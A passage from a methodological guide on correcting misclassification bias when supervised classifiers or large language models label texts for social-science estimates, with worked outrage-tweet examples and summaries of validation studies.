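| Prediction-powered, basic | 0.105 | 0.012 | 0.082 to 0.128 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.3 | 0.1015 | 0.009 | 0.084 to 0.119 |

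The improvement over hand coding alone is small, and its size depends on the correlation between the classifier's labels and the coders'. As *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes, the square of that correlation is the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. For the target tweets the correlation is 0.35 and its square is 0.12, so the classifier can remove at most about 12 percent of the estimate's variance. The researcher would get the same precision without the classifier by coding about 1,130 tweets, so the classifier's labels for 100,000 tweets add about as much precision as hand-coding 130 more.

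On American tweets, the same classifier's labels have a correlation of 0.71 with the coders' labels, and adding them to 1,000 hand-coded tweets would improve the estimate about as much as hand-coding nearly 1,000 more. The classifier's accuracy is 0.86 in both countries, so its error rate is 0.14. A rough check for the basic version of the correction is to compare this error rate with π(1 − π), the variance of the coders' labels. The error rate is below the variance in the American sample (0.24), so the classifier helps there, but above the variance in the target sample (0.09).

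Even a weighted classifier can make an estimate less precise, because the researcher has to estimate the best weight from the coded texts. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for a cross-fitted version of the method, derived for normally distributed data. The classifier's correlation with the human codes has to exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2) for the method to improve precision. The threshold is 0.045 for 1,000 coded tweets and 0.35 for 20, and the outrage classifier's correlation is about 0.35. With a reasonable sample, the weighted version is unlikely to reduce precision, but a researcher with a weak classifier would gain more by spending any remaining money on paying coders to code more texts.

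### Design-based supervised learning

The formulas above assume a simple random sample. Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning for samples in which some texts had a higher chance of selection, and for regressions as well as totals. It has four steps:

1. Draw texts for hand-coding, recording each text's probability of selection, p.
2. Train a model to predict the coders' label from the classifier's output and anything else known about the text, such as its author's party. Cross-fit it, so that no text's own label affects its prediction, g.
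3. Give every text in the corpus a corrected label. For a text that nobody coded, this is g. For a text with a coder's label y, it is g + (y − g)/p.
4. Calculate the average or run the regression with the corrected labels in place of the true ones.

In the running example, p is 0.01. The simplest model predicts 0.36 for each flagged tweet and 0.06 for each unflagged one, and uncoded tweets keep those values. A flagged tweet that the coders labelled as outrage gets 0.36 + 0.64/0.01, or about 64, and one that they rejected gets 0.36 − 0.36/0.01, or about −36. These values make no sense as labels for single tweets, but the average over the corpus is right because each coded tweet represents 100 tweets. That average is 10.15 percent, apart from small changes due to cross-fitting, so in this simple case the method agrees with the weighted prediction-powered estimate.

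The model in step 2 can be badly wrong without biasing the result, because the second part of the corrected label removes its average error. A bad model only makes the result less precise. The researcher must know every text's chance of selection, and that chance can never be zero, which rules out keyword samples. The researcher also needs access to the target texts during coding.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. For 17 of them, they used a language model's labels and 100 hand-coded texts to estimate how common each category was. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points for four of these datasets, averaged over categories.

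| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Model's labels alone | Hand coding alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Combining the model's labels with the hand-coded ones helped most where the model was fairly accurate, and made almost no difference for toxicity and hate speech. For emotion, the model's labels alone had the smallest typical error, but a researcher could not have relied on them. Their 95 percent intervals contained the true share only 67 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the combined estimate.

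The remaining dataset contained bills from the US Congress. Egami and colleagues used a regression to relate a bill's topic (macroeconomics or something else) to its sponsor's chamber, party and ideology. When the two kinds of bill were equally common, the method's error was 14 percent smaller than with hand coding alone. The reduction was 31 percent when the language model was given five examples and labelled the bills more accurately.

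In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets by measuring how close each came to the regression coefficients that expert labels for every text would have given. Both did better on average than hand coding alone, and design-based supervised learning usually came closest. But on a misinformation dataset it did worse than hand coding alone, and they could not find out why. They set a minimum of 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable below that. Once the sample exists, running both methods takes little extra work, and a large disagreement between them would be a useful warning.

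### When the coders also make mistakes

Both methods treat the coders' labels as correct. If the coders miss sarcasm, the corrected estimate will contain the same error, however large the corpus. Having an expert review all 1,000 tweets would solve this but may cost too much.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second layer of correction so that the expert reviews only some of the tweets. The coders label the whole sample, and the expert labels a random subset of it, again drawn with known probabilities. A model learns to predict the expert's label from the coders' labels and the classifier's score. The researcher corrects those predictions with the expert's actual labels, in the same way as before, then uses the result to correct the classifier.

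The expert can concentrate on tweets on which the coders disagreed. The outrage researcher might send the expert 80 percent of these and 10 percent of those on which they agreed. The expert must see some of the agreed tweets because two coders can make the same mistake, and the researcher would otherwise have no way to detect it.

In simulations with 50,000 texts, where coders labelled a tenth of them and an expert reviewed between a tenth and a quarter of those, the method's intervals contained the true value as often as they should. Across these simulations and a second set of experiments using real Wikipedia comments, the method reduced error by a modest 10 to 17 percent compared with using only the expert's labels, provided that the coders' labels carried some information about the expert's. Chew and Williams define the true label as the one the expert would assign, so neither correction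 would fix the expert's mistakes or a misconceived codebook.

### Misclassification bias in regression

Many studies relate a classifier's labels to another variable. Suppose the outrage researcher wants to know whether outraged tweets get more shares, and outraged tweets actually average 20 shares while other tweets average 10. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to sharing, flagged tweets, of which 36% are outraged, will average 0.36 × 20 + 0.64 × 10, or 13.6 shares. Unflagged tweets will average 10.6, so the measured difference will be three shares instead of ten.

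This kind of error may well be related to sharing, and it can then reverse a finding, although researchers often regard it as harmless because they expect it to make their conclusions cautious. If the 50 outrage tweets that the classifier missed are mostly sarcastic, and sarcasm is popular, they might average 30 shares while the 50 it found average 10. Flagged tweets would then average 10 shares and unflagged ones 11.2, so outrage would seem to reduce sharing slightly when it actually doubles it.

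TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found such errors in Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. They ran it on 448,000 comments from news sites that people had labelled for toxicity and for whether the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Its accuracy was 92 percent and its F1 was 0.79, but it wrongly labelled comments as toxic more often when they disclosed an identity, though the correlation was only 0.12.

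That was enough to change the results of two regressions. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues predicted toxicity from likes and identity disclosure, they found a small negative effect of likes using Perspective's labels but no detectable effect using the human labels. When they predicted identity disclosure from likes and toxicity, they found a direct relationship between likes and disclosure using the human labels but missed it using Perspective's.

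Few researchers have corrected for misclassification. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, published between 2013 and 2021, that used supervised text classifiers. Of these, 85 percent reported a measure of performance such as precision or recall, 19 percent noted that misclassification might affect their measurements, and one study corrected for it.

### Maximum likelihood adjustment

TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a correction that models the classifier's errors together with the relationship of interest. For the question about shares, it would combine three models:

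- The main model predicts a tweet's shares from whether it expresses outrage.
- The error model predicts whether the classifier flags the tweet, given whether it expresses outrage and how many shares it got.
- The exposure model gives the probability that a tweet expresses outrage.

For a hand-coded tweet, the probability of the observed data is the product of the three. Nobody knows whether an uncoded tweet expresses outrage, so the method calculates the product once for each possibility and adds them:

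P(shares, flag) = Σₓ P(shares | x) × P(flag | x, shares) × P(x)

where x is 1 for outrage and 0 otherwise. The computer then searches for the parameters that make the whole dataset most probable. Including shares in the error model is what lets the method handle a classifier that misses the most popular outrage. If the classifier measures the outcome instead of the explanatory variable, the exposure model is unnecessary.

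The researchers tested the adjustment on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. Each dataset had between 1,000 and 10,000 texts, of which people had labelled 100 to 400. The classifiers were deliberately poor. The researchers compared the adjustment with three existing methods. Regression calibration predicts the true value from the classifier's label and other variables. Multiple imputation fills in the missing human labels many times and pools the results. A pseudo-likelihood method uses only summary figures such as precision and recall.

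| Classifier measures | Its errors | Accuracy | Result with uncorrected labels | Methods that recovered the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory variable | Random | 72% | Too close to zero | Adjustment, calibration, imputation |
| Explanatory variable | Related to the outcome | 74% | Wrong sign | Adjustment, imputation |
| Outcome | Random | 72% | Biased | Adjustment |
| Outcome | Related to an explanatory variable | 73% | Strongly biased | Adjustment |

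Only the maximum likelihood adjustment worked in all four situations, while the pseudo-likelihood method worked in none. This is a problem because researchers often have only a published precision and recall. Hand coding alone also gave the right answer every time, though less precisely. In the last situation, the maximum likelihood adjustment was much better than hand coding only when the dataset was large.

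These tests somewhat favour the new method, since its developers designed them and mostly gave it an error model of the correct form. When they left a relevant variable out of the error model, some estimates remained biased. The confidence intervals were also unreliable in some cases with few human labels. The simulations did not include design-based supervised learning. That method does not need a correct error model, but Egami and colleagues developed it for outcomes, not explanatory variables. It seems the safer choice when the classifier measures the outcome in a sample with known selection probabilities. The new method is more useful when outrage is the explanatory variable, as in the question about shares.

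TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise researchers to run the analysis on the hand-coded texts first. If these answer the question, researchers don't need a classifier. If not, they can use the texts to check whether the classifier's errors are related to other variables in the study, for example by comparing its recall on tweets with many and few shares. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected results together.

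### Why differences between groups shrink

A classifier can get the overall total nearly right while badly distorting a comparison between two groups, which is the simplest regression. In Yeste and Rosso's example, recall is 0.50 and the false positive rate is 0.05 in both groups.

| | True share | Found correctly | Flagged by mistake | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party manifestos | 14% | 7.0% | 4.3% | 11.3% |
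| News | 6% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| Difference | 8 points | | | 3.6 points |

Averaged over the groups, the classifier flags 9.5 percent of sentences, close to the true 10 percent, but the difference it measures between the groups is less than half the true one. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by r − f, the recall minus the false positive rate, which is 0.45 here. Even a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 would understate every difference by 15 percent.

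This shrinkage is predictable, and dividing by r − f would undo it, but this correction fails when the error rates differ between groups. In the earlier example of political supporters, outrage was equally common in both groups, at 10 percent. The classifier flagged 16 percent of opposition tweets and 12 percent of government ones because its recall was 0.70 for the opposition and 0.30 for the government side.

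| Estimate | Opposition | Government | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's count | 16% | 12% | 4 points |
| Prediction-powered, one correction for both groups | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| Adjusted count, one set of error rates | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| Prediction-powered, a separate correction for each group | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

Subtracting the overall error of four points from both groups leaves the false difference unchanged. The adjusted count divides that difference by 0.40, which makes it two and a half times as large. Only a correction based on coded tweets from each group removes it, but this correction reduces precision. With 500 coded tweets per group, the difference between the coders' two shares alone has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the study could not detect a real difference of two or three points.

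### A test on values in news and manifestos

Yeste and Rosso examined how these problems affect results on real data. Their classifier labels sentences with 19 values, and they compared its results with expert labels for 14,569 sentences held out from training. They made 19 comparisons between party manifestos and news, one for each value, and 684 between the documents' nine original languages. The classifier worked on English versions, mostly machine translations.

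The next table shows how the results depended on the counting method. A slope of 1 means differences kept their true size on average, and a slope of 0.5 means they shrank by half.

| Way of counting | Total, compared with the experts' | Slope, manifestos against news | Slope, between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 39% too low | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Threshold with the best macro-averaged F1 | 28% too high | 1.17 | 0.69 |
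| Prevalence-matched thresholds | 1% too high | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Average of recalibrated scores | Correct | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted counts | Within 4% | 2.6 to 3.9 | 1.6 to 2.0 |

The threshold with the best F1 overcounts because F1 ignores true negatives. When a category is rare, lowering the threshold adds many false positives from the large group of sentences outside the category, and correctly rejecting those sentences doesn't raise F1. With this threshold, the value of stimulation (excitement and novelty) seemed 8.5 points more common in manifestos than in news, but the true difference was 4.8 points.

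Recalibrating the scores gave a correct total but shrank both kinds of difference. The recalibration pooled all the documents, and about 90 percent of their sentences came from news. If manifestos express a value more often for reasons not visible in a single sentence, their average score stays too low. This method also produced significant differences between manifestos and news for five of the ten values where the experts' labels showed none. The intervals were too narrow to reflect this problem because they accounted for the choice of documents but not for errors that inflate one genre's count.

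Adjusted counts inflated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9, depending on the version. For concern for others' welfare and equality, a true difference of 10.2 points was estimated at 30.4. The classifier wrongly flagged 8.1 percent of manifesto sentences without this value but 2.8 percent of such news sentences, and its recall was also higher in manifestos (55 against 41 percent). These unequal error rates exaggerated the difference in the raw counts, which happened to offset the usual shrinkage, so the adjusted count corrected for shrinkage that had not occurred.

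The slope of 0.96 for prevalence-matched thresholds depends on the same coincidence, which did not occur in the comparison of languages and might not occur in another collection.

Correcting each language with its own coded documents worked much better. The experts' labels showed 126 significant differences between languages. For each method, the table gives the share of these differences that it also found to be significant and in the same direction, and its average error over all 684 comparisons.

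| Method | Significant differences found | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence-matched counts | 49% | 1.29 |
| Counts divided by the measured shrinkage | 50% | 1.54 |
| Hand-coded documents alone | 74% | 1.34 |
| Prediction-powered, separately for each language | 86% | 0.94 |

The classifier helped here, since the combined estimate was better than the one from the hand-coded documents alone. Dividing the differences between groups by the measured shrinkage brought their average size back to about 0.90 of the truth, but it magnified random errors in the small differences. A researcher who can't code texts from every group might still use this correction, with shrinkage measured on the same kind of comparison. When Yeste and Rosso corrected differences between genres using the shrinkage measured between languages, the correction inflated the differences by about half.

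The 86 percent figure required about 58 coded documents per language. With 22, the prediction-powered estimate detected 60 percent of the significant differences, compared with 51 percent for counts. With about six, it did worse than counts. Documents averaged 28 sentences, so coding 22 of them meant coding more than 600 sentences in each language. The outrage researcher should probably expect to code several hundred tweets from each group, and more if outrage is rare.

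### When coding teams differ

A different team coded each language in this test. The coders found at least one value in 30 percent of French and English sentences and in 86 percent of Hebrew sentences. Texts of the same two genres are unlikely to differ that much, so a good part of the gap is probably due to the teams. The prediction-powered estimates can't separate the teams' habits from real differences between the languages, because they correct the classifier towards each team's labels. Some of their advantage over plain counts may come from reproducing those habits, since the expert labels used as the standard came from the same teams.

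Yeste and Rosso checked this by comparing each value's share of all the values found in a language, which removes differences in how readily teams assign labels overall. Their conclusions about the methods stayed the same. However, a team that assigns one value more readily than other teams do would still distort the comparison. The comparison of manifestos with news is safer, because the same team coded both genres within each language, and comparing only texts in the same language gave almost the same ranking of differences.

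The outrage researcher faces this problem when comparing two countries. Suppose outrage makes up 10 percent of tweets in both, but the coding team in one country doesn't count anger that is mixed with a joke and labels only 7 percent. With 1,000 coded tweets per country, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, so the three-point gap is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02). The researcher might report that people in one country are less outraged, and could easily find a cultural explanation. Coding more tweets would only make the false result look more certain, and no correction of the classifier would remove it, even if the two teams had agreed on the definition of outrage.

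Some of the tweets therefore need labels from a common source, and Chew and Williams's method offers a way to use them. A panel of coders who know both countries would replace the expert and relabel a random part of each team's sample without seeing the earlier labels. The researcher would then correct each team's labels towards the panel's, and the classifier towards the corrected labels, so that the estimates for both countries follow one standard. The panel would have to relabel several hundred tweets from each country to tell whether a three-point difference comes from the countries or from the coders. If it relabels only 200 tweets from the stricter team and finds outrage in six that the team had rejected, the estimated gap between team and panel is three points, give or take 2.4.

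## When the classifier is a large language model

Instead of adapting the American classifier, the outrage researcher could give a large language model the codebook's definition and coding rules, add a tweet, and ask whether the tweet expresses moral outrage. This requires no training data. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports that several good models can code 50,000 posts for a few dollars. The researcher still has to compare the labels with a random sample of hand-coded target tweets, but it is harder to say exactly what the comparison validates.

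### The prompt and the model version are part of the instrument

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain a prompted model as an enlarged logistic regression. The model turns the prompt and the tweet into a long list of numbers, h. It then gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability:

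P(token i) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Here wᵢ is the list of weights the model learned for token i in training. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", this is a logistic regression in which the log-odds of "yes" are (w_yes − w_no) · h. The film review classifier computed its features from the review alone, but a large language model takes the prompt and the tweet as one sequence, so h depends on both. Rewording the prompt therefore changes the features of every tweet.

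Changing the prompt can greatly affect how well a model's codes match human ones. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* describes studies in which GPT models looked for appeals to authority in people's comments. When researchers asked GPT-4 about each moral value separately, it found only about 15 percent of the comments that human coders had marked for authority. When other researchers listed all the values at once and asked which applied, it flagged so many comments that at most 19 percent of the flags were correct. Those two studies used different texts, which may explain part of the difference. A third study kept the texts the same and added examples to the prompt. The model went from flagging authority 96 percent more often than people did to 38 percent less often.

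The model can also change. Fang and colleagues warn that companies may update a model without notice and withdraw old versions. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, repeated 14 coding tasks with GPT-4 in April and November 2023 and found that F1 rose by only 0.022. This is reassuring, but only for those seven months. A model with downloadable weights is safer because the researcher can keep a copy, although different settings or computing environments can still change some labels.

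### Training data that nobody outside can inspect

The makers of the American classifier can say which tweets they trained it on, but the training data of most large language models are largely unknown and include much of the public web. The researcher therefore can't tell whether tweets from the target country lie inside the source domain. Nor can the researcher calculate importance weights or measures of divergence, because both compare target texts with source texts. The only safe course is to treat every new population as a target domain.

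A model that is fluent in a language may still code texts in that language differently from human coders. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites a comparison of ten models with survey answers from 20 countries. The models' answers about values most closely matched those from the United States, even when the models came from elsewhere. A model's survey answers may not predict how it codes tweets, but they give some reason to worry about a category defined by what the writer considers a moral wrong.

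Public test sets create a further problem, known as contamination. If a dataset and its labels were on the web, the model may have been trained on them, and a high score may partly reflect memorization. Newly coded target tweets avoid this problem because the coders' labels were not in the training data, even if the tweets were.

### GPT-4 on unpublished datasets

Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, avoided contamination by getting 11 datasets from password-protected archives or directly from the researchers who made them. They had GPT-4 repeat 27 of the original coding tasks, such as deciding whether Cold War documents concerned military matters. The median F1 was 0.71, and scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. In nine of the tasks, either precision or recall was below 0.5. Two tasks on the same collection of political speeches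 had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81, so a high score on one category doesn't guarantee a high score on another, even in the same texts.

Some of the scores were probably low because the categories were rare, since prevalence ranged from 0.04 to 71 percent. Pangakis and Wolken also report poor results on tasks that needed cultural knowledge, such as telling national, racial and religious identities apart. Revising the prompts after reading the errors usually helped only a little. GPT-4 did better than BERT classifiers they trained on 250 labelled texts on 18 of the 27 tasks, but BERT classifiers trained on 1,000 did better than GPT-4 on 10 of the 14 tasks with enough labels.

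GPT-4 is long out of date and the study's scores are now of historical interest, but one of its techniques is still useful. The researchers had GPT-4 label each text several times, adjusting a setting called temperature so that its answers could vary. It gave the same label every time for about 85 percent of texts, and its accuracy on those was 19 points higher than on the rest. The outrage researcher could use this technique to find tweets whose labels vary and have people read them. It won't catch a misreading that the model repeats every time, such as taking "wicked" in the American sense.

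### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined what happens when researchers use a model's labels to test hypotheses. They use "hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, intentionally or not. They took 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets that already had reference labels, mostly from human coders. They then had 18 models label the texts, with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

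The researchers then made 2,361 comparisons, each between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump". They ran each comparison once with the reference labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the reference labels showed none, failed to show one that the reference labels showed, or showed it in the opposite direction.

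| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference. By that measure, the smallest Llama model was hardly better than random labels. The rate of wrong conclusions also varied by task, from as low as 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent with some models for classifying ideology, factuality or the framing of an issue. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41 percent on average.

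This test is strict because it counts a conclusion as wrong if the reference labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, even though the results are nearly the same. Error rates approached 70 percent for comparisons close to the 0.05 threshold, but were still substantial far from it. Models released since GPT-4o may do better, though going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the error rate by only five percentage points.

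High accuracy gave only weak protection against wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues used a regression to predict wrong conclusions, and F1 accounted for about 8 percent of the variation it explained. Prompt style accounted for less than 1 percent. In one task on essays, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This may be partly because the study used weighted F1, which a common category dominates. On the target tweets in the running example, the outrage classifier has a weighted F1 of 0.87 but an F1 of only 0.42 for outrage. An overall score also hides any difference in errors between the groups. Close agreement among human coders didn't predict fewer wrong conclusions, and a model that passed the alternative annotator test could still produce them.

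A dishonest researcher could often get the result they wanted by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94 percent of the comparisons with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68 percent of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. An honest researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one whose results look most sensible risks similar errors. The outrage researcher should therefore choose the model and prompt by their performance on the tuning tweets, before comparing any groups.

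### Twenty-one ways to use human labels

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether a limited number of human labels could prevent these errors. They compared 21 procedures, which differed in how they chose the texts for people to code, how they used the resulting labels, and which model labelled the rest.

How the human labels were used mattered most. Replacing the model's labels with human ones on the coded texts, while keeping the model's labels elsewhere, still produced false differences in at least 30 percent of the comparisons where no difference existed. Discarding the model and analysing only 100 randomly chosen human labels reduced this to about 10 percent. Correction methods such as design-based supervised learning also greatly reduced false differences, but they missed real ones much more often than replacement did, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone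 gave the lowest overall rate of wrong conclusions, about 20 percent. How the coded texts were chosen made little difference. Picking the model that did best on those texts, instead of always using GPT-4o, reduced wrong conclusions by about four percentage points.

The success of 100 human labels is less impressive than it sounds, because a small sample seldom shows a significant difference of any kind. Suppose 15 percent of opposition tweets and 5 percent of government tweets express outrage, and coders label 50 tweets from each side. The standard error of the difference is about six percentage points, so the researcher would miss the difference about 60 percent of the time, but would almost never miss it with 500 tweets from each side.

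The comparison also favours hand coding because the datasets were small. None contributed more than 10,000 texts, and the 1,000 coded texts could make up as much as 70 percent of a dataset, so results from the coded texts tended to be close to those from the whole dataset. In Yeste and Rosso's test on values, separately corrected estimates for each language found more of the real differences than hand coding alone. The better approach for the outrage researcher depends mainly on how closely the model's labels correlate with the coders', which the researcher can measure in the hand-coded sample.

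### Correct labels for the wrong reasons

All of these tests treat agreement with the reference labels as the goal. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* argues that agreement shows only that a model is reliable, since the model may reach the right label through something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, if angry words and outrage usually occur together, a model could match the coders' labels on most outrage tweets by responding to angry words, without checking for a moral wrong.

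One of the paper's examples is a study in which four models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories. In ten of these, the best model's errors were related to who was speaking, for instance whether the person was a refugee or a host. A classifier trained on the human codes had this problem in only one category. However, the best model's average F1 was only 0.41, which would have raised doubts in ordinary validation, and calculating error rates separately for refugees and hosts would have exposed the bias. The example therefore doesn't show that comparison with human labels is insufficient.

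A study of speed dating provides better evidence. ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts and judged whether the daters were attracted to each other. Their judgments correlated with one another at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the pair exchanged contact details. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. The researchers could detect this shared mistake only because they could compare the judgments with an independent outcome, and no such outcome exists for outrage.

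Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested directly whether models apply the definitions they receive. They swapped the definitions among the category names in three political codebooks, so that "rally", for example, might come with the definition of another type of protest. A model that followed the codebook would use each name in its new sense. The table shows the results for the language model Mistral-7B.

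| Texts | Categories | Followed the new definition | Kept the original meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 11% | 56% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 13% | 21% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3% | 30% |

The remaining answers matched neither the original meanings nor the new definitions. Fine-tuning on human-labelled texts made Mistral-7B and a similar Llama model more accurate on the ordinary task, but it mainly strengthened their reliance on the original meanings. Only one of the six combinations of model and dataset showed a reliable increase in following the new definitions, of two percentage points.

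The experiment is artificial, both models are small by current standards, and people might also struggle with a codebook that calls a march a rally. Still, the result matters to researchers who have adapted a definition for another country. If the local codebook defines outrage to include cold, formal rebukes, a model may still apply the sense of "outrage" that was usual in its training data. Researchers can check for this by replacing the word with a neutral name such as "category A", or by reversing one rule and seeing whether the labels of the affected tweets change.

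For some purposes, the model's reasons don't matter if its labels match the coders'. When the researcher only wants the prevalence of outrage in the population that the coded tweets came from, the correction methods in the previous section work however the model arrived at its labels. The reasons matter when the researcher applies the model to later tweets or to another country, where angry words and outrage may no longer go together. They also matter when the coders may have used the same shortcut as the model, because comparing the model's labels with theirs can't reveal it.

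The paper's remedy, grain calibration, splits the concept into yes-or-no questions. For outrage, these might be whether the tweet describes an act, whether the writer treats it as morally wrong, and whether the writer is angry or disgusted about it. The model answers each question and quotes the words that support its answer. An explicit rule, with weights fitted to human codes, then combines the answers. If nearly all the weight falls on the question about anger, the instrument is measuring anger. The proposal is plausible, but the paper includes no experiment testing it, and a model could take a shortcut on each smaller question too.

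### Recent evidence across languages and cultures

The most convincing results in favour of models come from tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on coders. Haman cites a study in which GPT-4 classified political tweets by affiliation more accurately than experts or crowd workers did, with the correct affiliation known independently. Such a result doesn't guarantee correct conclusions, since Baumann and colleagues found error rates above 65 percent with some models on tasks that included classifying the ideology of tweets.

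Haman's own benchmark has 1,000 invented posts about academic research, in five categories including praise, criticism and sarcasm. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels on 97 to 99 percent of posts. But three larger models supplied those labels, and a post entered the benchmark only if all three agreed, though Haman checked the labels afterwards. The scores therefore show that cheap models can match expensive models' labels on clear cases, which may be quite different from agreeing with local coders about real tweets.

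In recent tests, native speakers have usually agreed with one another more than models agreed with them. For *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities* (2026), two native speakers labelled 200 Arabic tweets and had a kappa of 0.91. On the tweets where they agreed, kappa with their labels was 0.63 for GPT-4.1 and 0.33 for Qwen3. The sample deliberately included 60 tweets on which the models had conflicted, so the models would probably do better on a random sample. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports the same pattern for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a kappa of at least 0.80 between native speakers within each language. However, the coders of non-English texts started from labels that a lead coder had assigned using a translation, which would make them agree more than if they had labelled the texts from scratch.

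In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. On the larger of two sets of features, the best model had an average F1 of 0.41. Models did fairly well on features that the texts state outright, such as whether a ritual was a funeral, and badly on those that require inference, such as psychological discomfort. A single expert had coded nearly all of these features, so an unknown share of the disagreement may come from the expert's mistakes.

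Goodall and colleagues had two people code six other features, which concerned synchronised movement and song. The models also did worse on the features the coders agreed on less (r = 0.61), though the best model matched human reliability on synchronised dancing. The average kappa was 0.57 between the people but 0.23 between models, so models given the same codebook can't be assumed to agree. Most models also reported absent features more often than people did, while people tended to miss features that were present.

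When human and model labels disagree, the human labels aren't always right. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which studied evaluative language in English, neither the human nor the model labels were consistent enough to train a classifier. The human coders were not native speakers, and the guidelines didn't specify whether to count implied evaluations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that two rounds of human ratings for translations into Hindi and Thai agreed no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggested that something had gone wrong in one of them. The outrage researcher could likewise use a model to find a coder or a batch of tweets whose labels need checking. A person who knows the language should then decide who was right, because the model may share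 one coder's mistake.

Comparisons can also be unfair to models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* points out that coders who discuss a practice batch learn information that the model does not receive. The researcher can reduce this gap by including the coders' decisions from that discussion in the prompt.

Researchers also use models to grade the answers of other AI systems, and each new system, language or task is a new domain for the grader. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) used one model to judge which of two spoken-language systems gave the better answer, and native speakers of eight languages checked its verdicts. The grader agreed with them in 75.6 percent of cases for one system and 52.4 percent for another, and kappa was only 0.19 for both. Graders can do much better on a well-defined task. In *Same violence, different answer*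 (2026), two models coded how AI systems responded to questions about coercive control of women, and native speakers with experience in the field coded 542 of the responses without knowing which system produced them. Kappa for the main outcome ranged from 0.77 in French to 0.97 in Arabic and Hindi. The design of the check also matters. For *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026), people confirmed 104 of a grader's 117 decisions, but they could see each decision before judging it. They also checked only one of the systems the grader had graded.

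### What a validation report should contain

Published research often leaves out what readers need to judge a model's labels. *Validating LLMs in social science* examined eight leading journals and found 27 papers, published between 2023 and 2025, that used prompted models for a total of 50 measurement tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight of the tasks. For 29, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it, such as by asking whether a post was "offensive". The papers explained for only six tasks how they turned the model's answers into labels.

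Even when papers reported validation, it was sometimes minimal. One reference sample had 50 posts from a collection of 68,000. If a tenth of the posts belonged to the category, the sample would contain only about five, too few to measure recall. Some papers used another program's labels as the reference. Researchers who had built or customised that program consistently checked it on their own task, but most who used a ready-made one did not.

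Refusals are easy to overlook. Models and their content filters sometimes refuse to label a text, and the most outraged tweets may be the most likely to trigger a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 50 of the 1,000 target tweets, and 30 of those 50 express outrage. Dropping them would lower the measured prevalence from 10 percent to 7.4 percent (70/950), even if the model labeled every remaining tweet correctly.

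The following table combines recommendations from that review, Baumann and colleagues, and Fang and colleagues with the checks described in earlier sections.

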